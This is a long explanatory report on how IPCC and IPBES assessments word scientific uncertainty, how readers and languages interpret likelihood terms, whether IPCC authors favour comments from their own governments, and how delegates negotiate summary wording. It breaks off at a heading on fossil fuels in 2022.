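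"Nature's contributions to people" came later, mainly from experts, including the Argentine ecologist Sandra Díaz, and replaced "nature's benefits to people" in 2017. The new phrase also covers harm, such as disease and crop pests, and its supporters wanted to give more room to cultures that don't think of nature as providing services. The experts' backgrounds may have influenced this change, though their disciplines are as plausible an explanation as their nationalities. "Mother Earth" came more from a government than from experts, so it is weak evidence of what a different mix of experts would have written.

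Switching from the term "ecosystem services" to "nature's contributions to people" has not clearly changed what assessments conclude about the state of nature. In 2005, the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment found that people were degrading or overusing 15 of the 24 ecosystem services it examined. In 2019, the IPBES global assessment found that 14 of 18 categories of nature's contributions had declined since 1970. The categories and dates differ, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the wording, but both assessments found that most of what they examined was in decline. The new term gave authors a different way to describe the loss of spiritual and religious values, which the 2005 assessment had already counted among its services.

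## How certainty is worded and read across countries

Two panels that cover the same risks can leave governments with different impressions if one writes more cautiously. In 2007 the IPCC judged it "very likely" that heatwaves, other hot extremes and heavy rain would keep becoming more frequent. Authors could have softened this sentence in three ways, shown here for heavy rain.

| Wording | Effect of the change |
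|---|---|
| Heavy rain will very likely become more frequent | None: this is the original claim, with a probability of at least 90% |
| Heavy rain will likely become more frequent | Lower probability: at least 66% |
| Heavy rain will become more frequent (medium confidence) | Lower confidence: the evidence is weaker or less consistent, and the sentence gives no probability |
| Heavy rain will very likely become more frequent in some regions | Qualifying phrase: the same probability for a smaller claim |

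A government that reads "likely" knows roughly what odds to plan for. If it reads "medium confidence", it should expect that new research could change the finding. If it reads "in some regions", it can't tell whether its own region is included.

A qualifying phrase can make a sentence look more certain. Authors who are 80 percent sure of a claim about the whole world may be 95 percent sure that it holds in some regions. If they add "in some regions", they can change "likely" to "very likely", and anyone who counts only the calibrated terms will think they have become bolder.

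The IPCC has hedged the same kind of claim about hurricanes in two of these ways. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues recount in *Climate change prediction* that the 2007 report called a human contribution to the rise in intense tropical storms "more likely than not". A 2012 special report gave such a claim "low confidence". Both phrases sound weak, but only the 2007 wording means that the odds are better than even.

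### From words to numbers

Readers don't necessarily interpret the IPCC's terms as its scale defines them. Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, describes a survey that he and three colleagues published in 2014. It drew almost 11,000 valid responses from 25 samples of the public, in 17 languages. Participants read eight sentences from IPCC reports, including the one about heatwaves and heavy rain. For each, they gave their best estimate of the probability the authors meant, and lower and upper limits.

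The researchers randomly split the participants into two groups. One saw the sentences as the IPCC prints them, with its table of definitions. The other saw the numerical range beside the term every time, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)".

| Term | Readings that matched the IPCC's range, table only | Readings that matched, range beside the term |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 19% | 37% |
| Likely | 38% | 48% |
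| Unlikely | 37% | 43% |
| Very unlikely | 16% | 32% |

In every sample, people read the terms as closer to 50 percent than the IPCC intended. Most took "very likely" to mean around 70 percent, according to Fordham University, where Budescu works. Printing the ranges roughly doubled the share of correct readings for the two most extreme terms and brought readings in different languages closer together, but about 60 percent of readings still fell outside the printed range. Budescu suggested to SciDev.Net (Verma, Howgego and Padma) that some people may have let their own beliefs about the climate influence their answers.

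This pull towards the middle makes probable harms sound less likely and remote ones more likely. Mother Jones' *It Is “Very Likely” That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014) gives 41 percent as the public's average reading of "very unlikely", which the IPCC uses for probabilities of 10 percent or less. But readers who overestimate a remote risk may still not take it seriously. In a University of Essex survey of more than 4,000 UK residents, some of the IPCC's wording made people think that scientists were "divided" and their predictions "extreme or implausible" (Gilliver, 2025).

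The IPCC could instead change its definitions to fit its readers. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) used American answers from the same survey to set new ranges, then tested them on the British and Australian answers. The share of answers that matched the definitions rose from about a quarter to 40 percent or more. But "likely" would then begin at 40 or 45 percent, so IPCC authors could apply it to something that would probably not happen.

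Two Indians who helped write the IPCC's 2014 report on mitigation disagreed about Budescu's proposal to print the ranges, so their shared nationality evidently did not settle how they thought certainty should be worded. Shreekant Gupta told SciDev.Net that the IPCC should consider the proposal carefully. N. H. Ravindranath saw no need for change, because the policymakers at the report's launch had understood the existing terms and raised no serious objection.

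### China and the United Kingdom

People in different English-speaking countries seem to read probability terms almost identically. In the British and Australian samples that Ho and colleagues used, 27 and 25 percent of readings, respectively, matched the IPCC's ranges. Kucharski's *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* reports that Americans in a large quiz gave estimates about 1.03 times as high as Britons did for the same phrase, so if a Briton said 70 percent, an American would say about 72.

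Differences between languages can be much larger. *Lost in translation?* (Harris, Corner and colleagues, 2013) compared British readers of the English terms with Chinese readers of the terms in the IPCC's Chinese edition. The first study used 110 psychology students in London and 84 in Jinan, China. The second used 80 people in Hyde Park and 105 in a park in Jinan. Participants saw the terms without a climate sentence or a table of definitions, and gave the number that best matched what an expert would mean by each one.

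| Term | IPCC's meaning | Median, Chinese students | Median, people in the Jinan park |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | 86.5% | 80% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 70% | 70% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 50% | 50% |

The typical Chinese reader therefore took "likely" to mean a 50 percent chance, the same as "about as likely as not". British readings also fell short of the IPCC's definitions, but by less. Among the students, the average reading was 32 percentage points away from 50 percent in London and 20 points away in Jinan. In the parks, the distances were 24 points for the British and 19 for the Chinese, and the difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for age, sex and education. For "very unlikely", the Chinese participants in the park were closer to the IPCC's definition than the British.

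Part of the problem was that the IPCC's Chinese edition had mistranslated "unlikely" as a word that means "impossible", and 51 percent of the Chinese students gave it a probability of zero. Harris and colleagues used a better translation in their main comparisons, but they could not tell how much of the remaining difference came from the choice of Chinese words and how much from culture. The usual Chinese word for "likely" is also imprecise. In an earlier study that Harris and colleagues cite, Chinese speakers used it for probabilities from 20 to 95 percent.

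### Agreeing on a word inside a panel

Suppose one member of a panel reads "likely" as 50 percent and another reads it as 75 percent. They can approve the same sentence without noticing that they disagree. If the panel uses the IPCC's scale, which defines "likely" as a probability of at least 66 percent, governments will read the sentence that way, even though the first member meant 50 percent.

Two panel members who both think the probability is 70 percent may argue over whether to call it "likely" or "very likely", and an observer could mistake this for a national disagreement about the risk. Replacing one of them might change the published word even if the new member also thought the probability was 70 percent. Members can avoid these problems by stating numbers before they choose words.

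The Chinese results probably exaggerate how often this happens on the IPCC. IPCC authors work in English and can consult its likelihood scale, while Harris and colleagues tested members of the public and students who read Chinese terms without the scale. A Chinese climate scientist who has written in English for twenty years may read "likely" much as a British colleague does.

Professional habits could matter as much as language. Ho and colleagues set out the scales that American and British intelligence analysts used, which gave different ranges for every term they shared. A probability of 92 percent was "very likely" on the American scale and "almost certain" on the British one. A probability of 82 percent was "very likely" on both, but the strongest IPCC term for it was "likely". On a panel with no scale of its own, a former intelligence analyst and a climate scientist from the same country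 could easily mean different things by the same phrase.

### Do panels understate risks?

Readers who already discount strong terms will underestimate a risk even further if the scientists describing it were too cautious. Brysse and colleagues argue that climate scientists are usually too cautious, in that they demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one. They call this tendency "erring on the side of least drama".

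Their main evidence is a comparison of old projections with what happened. In 2001 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year on average, but between 1993 and 2006 it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year. Arctic summer sea ice also shrank faster than the models had simulated. The IPCC's projections left out the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost could release, although permafrost holds more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere.

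The 2007 report's treatment of the West Antarctic ice sheet shows how doubt about evidence can lead to a lower estimate. Satellite and field observations showed parts of the ice sheet changing much faster than the models allowed. The panel no longer trusted the models on this point, but better methods were only beginning to appear. It considered presenting several rough estimates or calling its figure a probable lower bound. Instead, it assumed that the flow of ice into the sea would stay roughly constant, and gave a range of 18 to 59 centimetres of sea-level rise by 2100, with a caveat. Individual scientists soon published estimates as high as two metres. Several panel members told Brysse's team that they had made the best judgment possible at the time. But a reader who remembered the range and forgot the caveat would have mistaken uncertainty about the ice sheet for evidence of a smaller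 risk.

The record is less one-sided than these cases suggest. The IPCC's first report projected too much warming, and later reports' temperature projections were about right. The IPCC was also slightly more forceful about hurricanes than a group of ten experts who later reviewed the question. Several of the underestimates are connected, since warmer oceans and melting ice both raise sea level. They are therefore weaker evidence than the same number of independent errors would be.

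Brysse and colleagues attribute the caution mainly to the values of science, which include restraint and a distrust of emotion. Scientists also remember the criticism that follows a false alarm. In February 1992, NASA warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected, no hole appeared, and conservative newspapers accused the agency of crying wolf. A NASA spokesman said it would not put out another press release until it had "a complete story to tell".

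Such attacks were fiercest in the United States, so authors who work there might hedge more than others. Brysse and colleagues doubt that American politics can explain the pattern, because the IPCC draws its authors from all over the world. They also found the same reluctance among geologists who resisted the idea that a meteorite had killed the dinosaurs, a question in which no industry or party had a stake. This suggests that caution is widespread, but some members of an international panel could still be much more cautious than others. If a few American authors held down an estimate that everybody signed, readers could not tell from the finished report.

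#### Counting the cautious words

Herrando-Pérez, Bradshaw and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Language Backs Conservatism in Climate-Change Assessments*, counted 3,191 calibrated terms in the IPCC's 2013 report on physical climate science, of which 1,979 expressed confidence and 1,212 likelihood. In the Summary for Policymakers, 59 percent of the confidence terms were medium or lower, and 58 percent of the likelihood terms were "likely" or "unlikely". The most certain terms, such as "virtually certain", were rare throughout. The researchers call this tone "remarkably conservative" compared with the overwhelming agreement among scientists that people are changing the climate.

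The count can't show that the authors understated anything, because much of the report concerns harder questions than whether people are changing the climate. A scientist who is sure that humans are warming the planet can still be rightly unsure what this will do to rainfall in one region. The count also misses the firmest findings, which IPCC authors may state as plain facts. For example, the headline statement that carbon dioxide has contributed most to the extra heat in the climate system contains no calibrated term, so it isn't counted.

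#### Evidence that summaries lean the other way

Galiani, Mettola La Giglia and Sosa (2026), in *Divergence in Climate Change Communication*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion to Brysse's. They used language models to score about 114,000 pairs of matching claims from all six rounds of IPCC reports and from the newspapers that covered them. The Summaries for Policymakers leaned towards the more severe end of the evidence presented in the longer technical summaries, mostly by stressing the higher figures within a range and to a lesser extent by dropping words of uncertainty. They stayed within the ranges that the IPCC's scientists had accepted.

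The shift was modest. In *Does the IPCC Exaggerate Climate Science?*, Pielke puts it at 4 to 13 percent of the maximum possible on a scale from −2 to +2. The top of that range is an average of about a quarter of a point, equivalent to one claim in four moving up a single step while the rest stayed the same.

Galiani's results don't refute Brysse and colleagues, because Galiani's team compared one IPCC text with another, while Brysse's compared projections with the real climate. Pielke, a longstanding critic of how the IPCC uses extreme scenarios, thinks the results do refute them, but a summary can stress the top of a range that is itself too low. The 2007 report may be an example, since it had the largest upward shift in Galiani's data and also left out faster ice loss in Antarctica.

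Neither result measures the authors' caution alone, because governments help write the summaries and sometimes ask for softer text. Authors may also anticipate these requests. An IPCC vice-chair quoted in Science|Business' *Playing semantics risks undermining climate action* said scientists were beginning to avoid terms that had caused trouble at earlier approval sessions. An author who drops a word for this reason may be responding to delegates from a country other than their own.

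### Does nationality affect how much authors hedge?

None of these studies answers the question. The studies by Brysse, Herrando-Pérez, Galiani and their colleagues all examined text written by many people and did not compare authors by country. Crippa and Bayer consider authors' nationality, but they test how authors treat government comments, not how sure the authors sound. The energy forecasts described earlier come closest to measuring experts' own certainty, and they showed no consistent difference between Americans and Europeans.

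An experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would give the same set of studies to scientists in the same discipline from two countries. Each scientist would privately state a probability and a level of confidence, then write the finding as a sentence, which would separate the three kinds of hedge. If individual probabilities had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, detecting a 5-point gap between the countries would take about 140 scientists from each.

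Researchers could separate language from nationality by randomly assigning bilingual Chinese scientists to work in Chinese or in English. If "likely" meant 50 percent to those working in Chinese and 70 percent to those using English, a panel could remove most of the difference by working in one language or by giving probabilities as numbers.

The scientists would then have to agree on a sentence in groups with different national mixes, since a group may be more cautious than its members were alone. If the probabilities agreed by similar groups had a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, detecting a 5-point effect would take about 40 groups of each kind, or 480 people in groups of six.

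The questions should also have answers that the researchers know and the participants don't, such as later readings from a set of tide gauges. Otherwise nobody could tell whether the more cautious scientists were understating the risk or the bolder ones were exaggerating it.

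## Whether IPCC authors favour comments from their own governments

In late November 2021 the IPCC sent governments a draft summary of its report on cutting emissions. They had until January 30, 2022 to submit written comments, according to Onmanorama (2021). The authors then revised the draft, and in March delegates began negotiating it. Researchers can study nationality more directly at the comment stage than at most others, because every comment comes from a named government.

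IPCC authors changed the summary a great deal in this revision. *Government Influence in Information Production in International Organizations* (Bayer and Crippa, 2025) reports that it grew from 17,359 to 22,212 words. If IPCC authors gave extra weight to comments from the countries where they work, a team from other countries would have produced a different text.

### What governments want changed

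Governments tend to comment on the passages that affect them most. Bayer and Crippa divided the draft into 40 parts and recorded which of 42 governments commented on each. Countries with more farm output or higher beef consumption were especially likely to comment on parts about land use, and countries with more industry were especially likely to comment on parts about capturing and storing carbon dioxide.

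Oil-rich countries also tended to send more comments overall. From oil wealth alone, the researchers' model predicts 3.3 comments per part for Spain, which has almost no oil, and 12.7 for Saudi Arabia. But Saudi Arabia sent about 200 comments by Crippa and Bayer's count, or roughly five per part, so the model greatly overstates the effect for the richest producers.

Two comments on the same sentence show what governments can gain. The draft described carbon capture as a way for industry to deal with "remaining CO2", meaning emissions left after other cuts. Norway, a major oil and gas producer, asked the authors to delete the phrase, which would have removed the limit to those emissions. Saint Lucia, a small island state, wanted a warning about the drawbacks of carbon capture. Bayer and Crippa point out that such requests need not be cynical, because a global report can leave out things that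 a government knows about its own country.

### Matching comments to authors

To find out whose requests succeeded, Crippa and Bayer started with all 4,954 comments and removed those they could not match cleanly to one country, one request and one passage. They also removed corrections of grammar and punctuation.

| Comments removed | Number | Comments left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4,954 |
| On several passages or the whole summary | 598 | 4,356 |
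| Making several points at once | 253 | 4,103 |
| From the European Union, which is not a single country | 304 | 3,799 |
| Purely editorial | 153 | 3,646 |

The main calculations use 3,642 of these comments. Two research assistants compared the draft with the revised text and recorded whether the IPCC authors had changed anything to address each comment, and whether they had deleted any words or part of a figure. The assistants agreed on 86 percent of answers about changes and 94 percent of answers about deletions. Crippa and Bayer settled the disagreements.

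Statements in the summary end with references to chapters of the full report, so the researchers assigned each comment to those chapters' authors. They counted authors who worked in the country that sent the comment as co-national, whatever their citizenship.

For example, the United States asked about a figure in which solar and onshore wind power had similar capacity but wind had twice the share of the electricity market. The figure drew on two chapters with 12 authors each. Three of the 24 authors worked at American universities, so the share of co-national academics was 12.5 percent. A fourth worked at an American research institute, which raised the share of all co-national researchers to 16.7 percent. The authors rewrote the caption to explain that a wind turbine produces about twice as much electricity as solar panels of the same capacity, so the comment counted as accepted.

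Crippa and Bayer print ten comments chosen at random, including these seven.

| Government | Request | Co-national academics | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Explain the market shares of solar and wind | 12.5% | Text changed |
| United Kingdom | Name specific policies, such as carbon trading, in place of a vague phrase | 11.1% | Text changed, words deleted |
| India | Delete the word "potential" | 3.9% | Text changed, words deleted |
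| India | Add that costs of deployment are higher | 8.3% | No change |
| Argentina | Replace "plant-based diets" with "low carbon options" | 0% | No change |
| Norway | Delete "for remaining CO2" | 0% | No change |
| Saudi Arabia | Rewrite a projection of warming that it called policy-prescriptive | 0% | No change |

IPCC authors acted on only three of the ten comments, all from countries with academics on the relevant team. Ten comments are far too few to establish a pattern, but the full set of comments shows a similar one.

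### Separating favouritism from good comments

Authors accepted 31 percent of all comments, and 8 percent led to a deletion. They accepted 37 percent of comments from the United States and from Germany, and 43 percent of those from Australia. These countries have many authors, but they also have well-staffed ministries that can write persuasive comments. Belgium and Saint Lucia had high acceptance rates with few or no authors.

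Crippa and Bayer therefore used a regression, a statistical method that estimates how one thing varies with another while holding other things constant. In simplified form, it is:

acceptance = β × share of co-national authors + country effect + passage effect + error

β is how much acceptance rises with each additional percentage point of co-national authors. The country effect, or country "fixed effect", accounts for anything that makes a government's comments more or less successful throughout the summary, such as fluent English. The passage effect accounts for anything that makes a passage easier or harder to change, whoever comments on it.

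Suppose authors accept 50 percent of British comments on a passage about energy, where some of the authors are British, and 35 percent on a passage about forests, where none are. If the acceptance rate for other governments' comments is also 5 points higher on energy, perhaps because the energy passage is badly written, British authorship can explain only 10 of the 15 points between the two British rates.

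### How much co-nationality mattered

With both adjustments, each additional percentage point of co-national academics on the team was associated with an acceptance rate about 0.7 percentage points higher. The predicted acceptance rate was 0.43 for a government with no co-national academics on the team and 0.63 when they made up about a third of it, though few teams come close to that share. For a passage about energy demand where British academics made up 12 percent of the team, a British comment had an estimated advantage of about 9 percentage points.

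The effect of a single appointment is more useful to someone choosing authors. If one more member of a 24-author team is an academic from the commenting government's country, the share of such academics rises by 1/24, or 4.2 percentage points. Multiplying that by 0.7 gives about a 3-point increase in acceptance. The plausible range is roughly 2 to 4 points, given the statistical uncertainty and assuming the regression has removed every other explanation.

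The predicted acceptance rate of 0.43 for governments with no co-nationals is well above the raw rate of 31 percent, although one would expect it to be lower. This is probably because predictions from this kind of model depend on which country and passage serve as the baseline. In a simpler version without the two adjustments, acceptance with no co-national academics is 28.6 percent, slightly below the raw rate. The 20-point gap between 0.43 and 0.63 doesn't depend on the baseline, so it is more informative than either figure alone.

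The effect on the whole summary is much smaller than 20 points, because most comments went to teams with few or no co-national academics. The simpler version implies an average co-national share of only about 2.4 percent. At 0.7 points of acceptance per point of share, co-nationality would account for about 1.7 points of the overall acceptance rate, or around 60 of the roughly 1,100 accepted comments.

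The evidence on deletions is weaker. The predicted probability of a deletion rises from 0.04 to 0.08 as the share of co-national academics goes from the bottom to the top of its range, but the result is not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. It becomes clearer when Crippa and Bayer leave out comments on which their assistants disagreed, and weaker when they use a different type of regression. The result for acceptance in general holds under both changes and does not depend on any single country.

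One result fits favouritism less well. A government's comment was 7.1 points more likely to succeed if the chapter teams included at least one academic from its country, but only 4.2 points more likely if the authors named on the summary did. The named authors presumably had more say over the summary than other chapter authors, so favouritism on their part should have produced a larger effect. Both estimates are imprecise, though, and the true effects could be equal.

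### The survey experiment

Crippa and Bayer also ran an experiment, so that differences in the quality of governments' comments would not affect the results. In late 2025 they invited all 1,201 IPCC authors who worked on the fifth and sixth assessments to take an anonymous survey. About 19 percent responded, and 167 completed enough of the experiment to be included in the main analysis.

Each author read six invented statements in the style of an IPCC report, each with an invented government comment, and said whether they would change the statement in response. The survey attributed half the comments to the government of the country where the author worked and the other half to another government chosen at random. Everyone read the same comments, so any consistent difference in acceptance had to come from the government named.

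The researchers had preregistered a prediction that authors would be more likely to accept comments from their own governments, but the results leaned slightly the other way.

| Group | Authors | Acceptance, other governments | Difference for own government |
|---|---|---|---|
| All authors | 167 | 54% | 5 points lower |
| Academics | 113 | 51% | 3 points lower |
| Academics and research institute staff | 148 | 52% | 4 points lower |
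| Non-researchers | 19 | 63% | 18 points lower |

In this simplest analysis, only the difference among non-researchers, who include ministry and company staff, was close to statistical significance. It became significant at the 5 percent level when Crippa and Bayer adjusted for differences between authors or between tasks. But it comes from 19 people, and a few of them could account for most of it. When Crippa and Bayer dropped comments that authors had found unrealistic, the difference shrank to between 10 and 14 points and was no longer significant at that level.

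The experiment was also too small to rule out modest favouritism. Crippa and Bayer calculate that they would have needed about 400 authors to reliably detect a difference of 5 points. Among academics, the results are consistent with anything from a bias of about 12 points against their own government to one of 7 points in its favour, and the true range is probably wider because everyone judged the same six comments.

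Two of the comments were requests to hedge a finding about the effects of climate change. One would have added that linking some damage to climate change "remains complex". The other would have lowered the confidence in a finding about crop failures and heat deaths from "high" to "medium-to-high", a level that doesn't exist on the IPCC's scale. Authors accepted these requests about 53 percent of the time when they came from other governments and about 38 percent of the time when they came from their own. A difference based on two comments could easily be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that authors soften findings to please their governments.

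### Can both results be right?

Crippa and Bayer think IPCC authors might favour comments from their own governments during a real review but not in the experiment. They offer two reasons for this, and acknowledge that they came up with both after seeing the results.

In a real review, authors can justify a change by pointing to the full report. The survey gave them no report to consult, so accepting a comment from their own government might have looked like nationalism. Several authors said their answers would depend on the underlying evidence. Crippa and Bayer also suggest that lacking this evidence made authors more cautious about accepting changes. Yet authors accepted about half the invented comments, compared with 31 percent of the real ones, perhaps because the invented comments were milder.

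The other reason is that teams handle real comments, whereas people answered the survey individually. People who know that a researcher is studying them may try to appear impartial, especially if they work for a ministry. This is plausible because seeing their own country on half the comments would make the survey's purpose fairly easy to guess. However, the survey was anonymous, so nobody could have held an answer against the respondent.

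Both explanations could be true, but Crippa and Bayer adjusted their theory after its prediction failed, so it needs a new test. Researchers could have small teams of authors judge comments together, with the relevant chapter in front of them, and randomly vary which government each comment is attributed to. If authors still favoured comments attributed to their own governments, the explanation would be much more convincing.

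The effect in the real comments also seems too large to come from individual favouritism alone. If a team of 24 divided its comments at random and each author decided alone, an additional co-national would handle only one comment in 24. To raise overall acceptance by 3 percentage points, that person would have to accept comments from home about 70 points more often than colleagues did, which is impossible if colleagues already accepted 43 percent. Either co-national authors influence many comments that they would not handle under random division, or the regression result reflects something else. They might have such influence if, for example, a team asks its Indian member whether a comment from India is correct.

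#### The career explanation

Crippa and Bayer argue that authors accept comments from their own governments because doing so helps their careers. Governments can appoint them to prestigious posts, and a report that highlights an author's field may attract research funding to that field. In the survey, 26 percent of authors said that building a record for future appointments was a reason to join the IPCC, and 27 percent wanted to influence priorities for climate research funding. About half had experienced, or heard colleagues describe, a conflict between promoting their own research and protecting the report's integrity.

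But the median survey respondent found it "rather implausible" that authors accept government comments to get their own research agendas into reports. This gives the theory little support, but it doesn't refute it, since people may be reluctant to admit such a motive.

The researchers' argument against direct government pressure is also shaky. They say that if governments pressured authors, the effect should be strongest among government employees, but they found no significant effect among non-researchers. However, the estimate for non-researchers was 0.5 points of acceptance per point of share, too imprecise to distinguish from the academics' 0.7. Among comments on which the two assistants agreed, the estimate was 0.6 for both groups and statistically significant for each. The non-researchers also included employees of companies and international organisations as well as ministry officials.

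*The Politics of Personal Ties in International Climate Science*, an earlier conference abstract by the same researchers, Bayer and Crippa, suggested a different explanation, that authors and officials had studied or worked together. The data on real comments fit either explanation, because they show which comments succeeded but not why.

### Other reasons a comment from home might succeed

Governments may get help from the same scientists who write the report, or from their close colleagues. The Norwegian Environment Agency submits Norway's comments, which come from several national authorities, and encourages Norwegian experts to take part in reviews, according to its *IPCC* page. Before governments filed their comments on the 2022 summary, the IPCC planned webinars for authors to explain the report and hear informal feedback, Onmanorama reported. An official who knows an author could easily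 phone afterwards to ask which changes the evidence would support.

Even without such contact, a country may be unusually strong in one subject. If Britain has many experts on energy demand, it will probably have more authors on that chapter and send better comments about it. The country effect removes only the general quality of British comments, and the passage effect removes only what is common to all comments on energy demand, so neither removes this advantage. Crippa and Bayer adjusted for the length, readability and vocabulary of comments, but these don't show whether a comment is correct. They could test this explanation by asking experts to rate the comments without telling them which country sent each one.

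As with the flood studies in Bengali, national expertise is part of a composition effect only if it reached the text through the authors. If British officials would have written the same good comments with no British authors on the team, their expertise is a confound. But a Brazilian author who knows how Brazil measures deforestation might accept a correction that colleagues would have dismissed, which would make the report more accurate.

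Bayer and Crippa report in *Governments as Reviewers in International Cooperation* that IPCC authors are more likely to make a change when governments agree in their comments. If a country with many authors on a topic also tends to have allies on that topic, some of its success in getting changes made may be due to those allies.

The coding counted any edit made in response to a comment as acceptance, whether the authors adopted the government's position or added a few words of clarification. The result could also mean that authors respond more readily to officials they know from their own country, without conceding more of substance. Co-nationality made no detectable difference for editorial comments, but that check can't settle the question because it covers only 153 comments and its margin of error includes the effect found in the main analysis.

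### Did the edits change findings about risk?

Crippa and Bayer recorded whether text changed, but not whether a risk became more or less likely, severe or certain. In their examples, explaining the market shares of wind and solar power makes a figure easier to read without changing its data, while deleting "potential" could make a claim stronger, depending on the sentence. The summary is mostly about ways to cut emissions, so many edits would concern costs or technologies rather than risks, even if they changed a finding.

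The review changed the tone of at least one important statement. *Government Influence in Information Production of International Organizations*, an early conference draft by Bayer and Crippa (2024), compares versions of a statement about how far growth in carbon dioxide emissions had outpaced improvements in energy efficiency. The revised version described the shortfall less strongly and left out changes in land use. This softened the account of a cause of climate change but didn't lower the estimate of the harm it will do. The comparison doesn't link the edit to authors from any particular country.

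The IPCC's *Downloads* page provides the comments on the 2022 summary and the authors' responses to them. Researchers could use these to identify edits that changed a probability, a confidence level or the description of a harm, then test whether authors made such edits more often when their own governments suggested them. The responses might also show whether authors gave weaker reasons for accepting changes from their own governments than from others.

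## How governments settle the wording of IPCC and IPBES summaries

Once IPCC authors have dealt with governments' written comments, delegates meet to approve the summary line by line. The national makeup of this meeting differs from that of the author team. Hughes's chapter *The Politics of Approval* (2024) shows that 14 countries supplied 60 percent of the authors who drafted the summaries of the fifth and sixth assessments. The United States, Germany and the United Kingdom alone supplied 34 percent. In the sessions that approved the three main reports of the sixth assessment, the EU and its member countries made 24 percent of the recorded interventions, India 15 percent, Saudi Arabia 11 percent and the United States 9 percent. The Indian delegation could have made the same interventions even if the IPCC had chosen no Indian authors.

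Most delegations are too small to follow every discussion. Of the 177 countries that attended at least one session approving a synthesis report, 104 had a single delegate, who can't attend two contact groups at once. But larger delegations don't always have more influence. Japan's delegation has averaged 15 people and India's about three, yet India spoke far more often during the sixth assessment. Delegations can also consist largely of people from outside organizations. Saint Kitts and Nevis sent four people to the approval of the latest synthesis report, three of them from Climate Analytics, an international research institute.

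### A sentence about past emissions

In March 2023, delegates met in Interlaken, Switzerland, to approve the summary of the synthesis report, which combined the findings of the sixth assessment. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–19 March 2023* (2023) describes the negotiation over a sentence about past carbon dioxide emissions. The draft focused on emissions from 1990 to 2019. India, supported by Saudi Arabia, China, South Africa, Brazil and Mexico, asked for wording from an earlier summary that 58 percent of emissions since 1850 occurred before 1990 and 42 percent after. New Zealand, the United States and Australia wanted to stress that emissions had accelerated. The IPCC authors said that including both figures would be accurate but would make the text longer, and delegates agreed to include both.

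Each side could use the result. Of the emissions, 58 percent came before 1990, when today's rich countries dominated industry. But the first period lasted 140 years and the second only 30, so average annual emissions were more than three times as high in the second. The change affects which countries look responsible for warming but not how dangerous warming is. If India and its allies had been absent, the published sentence would probably have left out the 58 percent figure, no matter who wrote the draft.

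Governments have less formal control over calibrated language. When Ecuador questioned the "high confidence" rating of a sentence about rapid warming, IPCC chair Hoesung Lee replied that such ratings were the authors' responsibility. Governments still try to change them. In 2007 China and Saudi Arabia proposed weakening the finding that greenhouse gases had "very likely" caused most of the recent warming, but the published summary kept the term. At another session that year, a lead author reportedly walked out after objections from the same two countries lowered the certainty of a statement, though accounts differ.

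### Which governments clash

A political science research note published in 2025 examines these disputes in the three main reports from each of the fifth and sixth assessments. Using the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's accounts of the plenary sessions, the researcher recorded, for each of 574 statements, which countries asked for a change and which defended the draft.

A statistical model then placed countries and statements on one scale. It treats a country that asks for a change as far from the statement, one that defends the draft as close to it, and one that stays silent as somewhere in between. The researcher anchored the scale by fixing Germany at 1 and Saudi Arabia at −1. The United States and other early industrialisers fell towards Germany's end, while India and other large emerging economies fell towards Saudi Arabia's.

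The main division was therefore among large emitters, not between them and the countries most vulnerable to climate change. A country's support for a US-led world order, as measured by its position in the UN General Assembly, accounted for 48 percent of the variation on the IPCC scale, while its total emissions accounted for only 13 percent. The researcher concludes that governments argue mainly over who is to blame for climate change and who should pay to limit it.

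In the model, a country with moderate views looks the same as one with nobody free to speak. If Tuvalu's only delegate is asleep or in another meeting, Tuvalu ends up near the middle of the scale and any disagreement it has with China goes unrecorded. The researcher acknowledges that small countries probably look moderate because they lack capacity. The Bulletin also doesn't name countries when it reports on contact groups. The model therefore provides good evidence of which countries argue in plenary, but weaker evidence of which countries disagree.

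#### Why certainty may not bring agreement

The research note also scored how often each pair of countries took the same side. The United States and Saudi Arabia agreed on 14 of the 574 statements and disagreed on 22, so their score was (14 − 22) / 574 × 100, or about −1.4. Countries further apart in the General Assembly tended to have lower scores, but the gap was smaller for statements that the IPCC authors had rated as less certain. For the countries furthest apart, the predicted score was 0.37 higher for the least certain statements than for the most certain ones. That would be like the United States and Saudi Arabia agreeing on two more statements. The estimate is imprecise, and the researcher calls the evidence only suggestive.

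To see why the pattern is plausible, suppose two large emitters expect to split the emission cuts that the science seems to require. If the evidence supports a cut of anywhere from 20 to 60 units, both gain by stressing the uncertainty and arguing for 20. If new research settles the figure at 60, any cut that one country avoids falls on the other, so they have more reason to fight over whose emissions the summary mentions.

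Cold War rivals behaved much like this at the IPCC's first approval sessions in 1990, when the science was less certain. The American delegation wanted to emphasise uncertainty, and the Soviet Union wanted to add caveats and mention possible benefits to agriculture. The research note also predicted that large and small emitters would disagree more over uncertain findings, but found no sign of this in the data. This was a weak test because few statements in recent summaries are very uncertain.

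### Figures removed in 2014

Delegates removed several figures from the summary of the IPCC's 2014 report on cutting emissions because they could not agree how to group countries. The draft showed emissions by region and by income group. Some developed countries favoured income groups, which would have separated fast-growing economies from the poorest countries. Several developing countries with rising emissions preferred the older division between developed and developing countries, under which only developed countries had binding targets. They feared that negotiators would use the income groups in talks on what became the Paris Agreement.

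A contact group worked on the problem for three days without solving it. Delegates then deleted four figures, the related text and references to the relevant parts of the full report, according to *The Politics of Approval*. The section on international cooperation shrank from 677 words to 233. Some of the authors later published the deleted figures in *Science*.

The authors had put the figures in the draft and still wanted people to see them, so their nationalities can't explain this deletion. As in the 1995 dispute over the value of a life, governments objected to how the report compared rich and poor countries. Readers lost information about who was emitting greenhouse gases, but the estimates of the gases' effects were in other reports.

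### Fossil fuels in 2022

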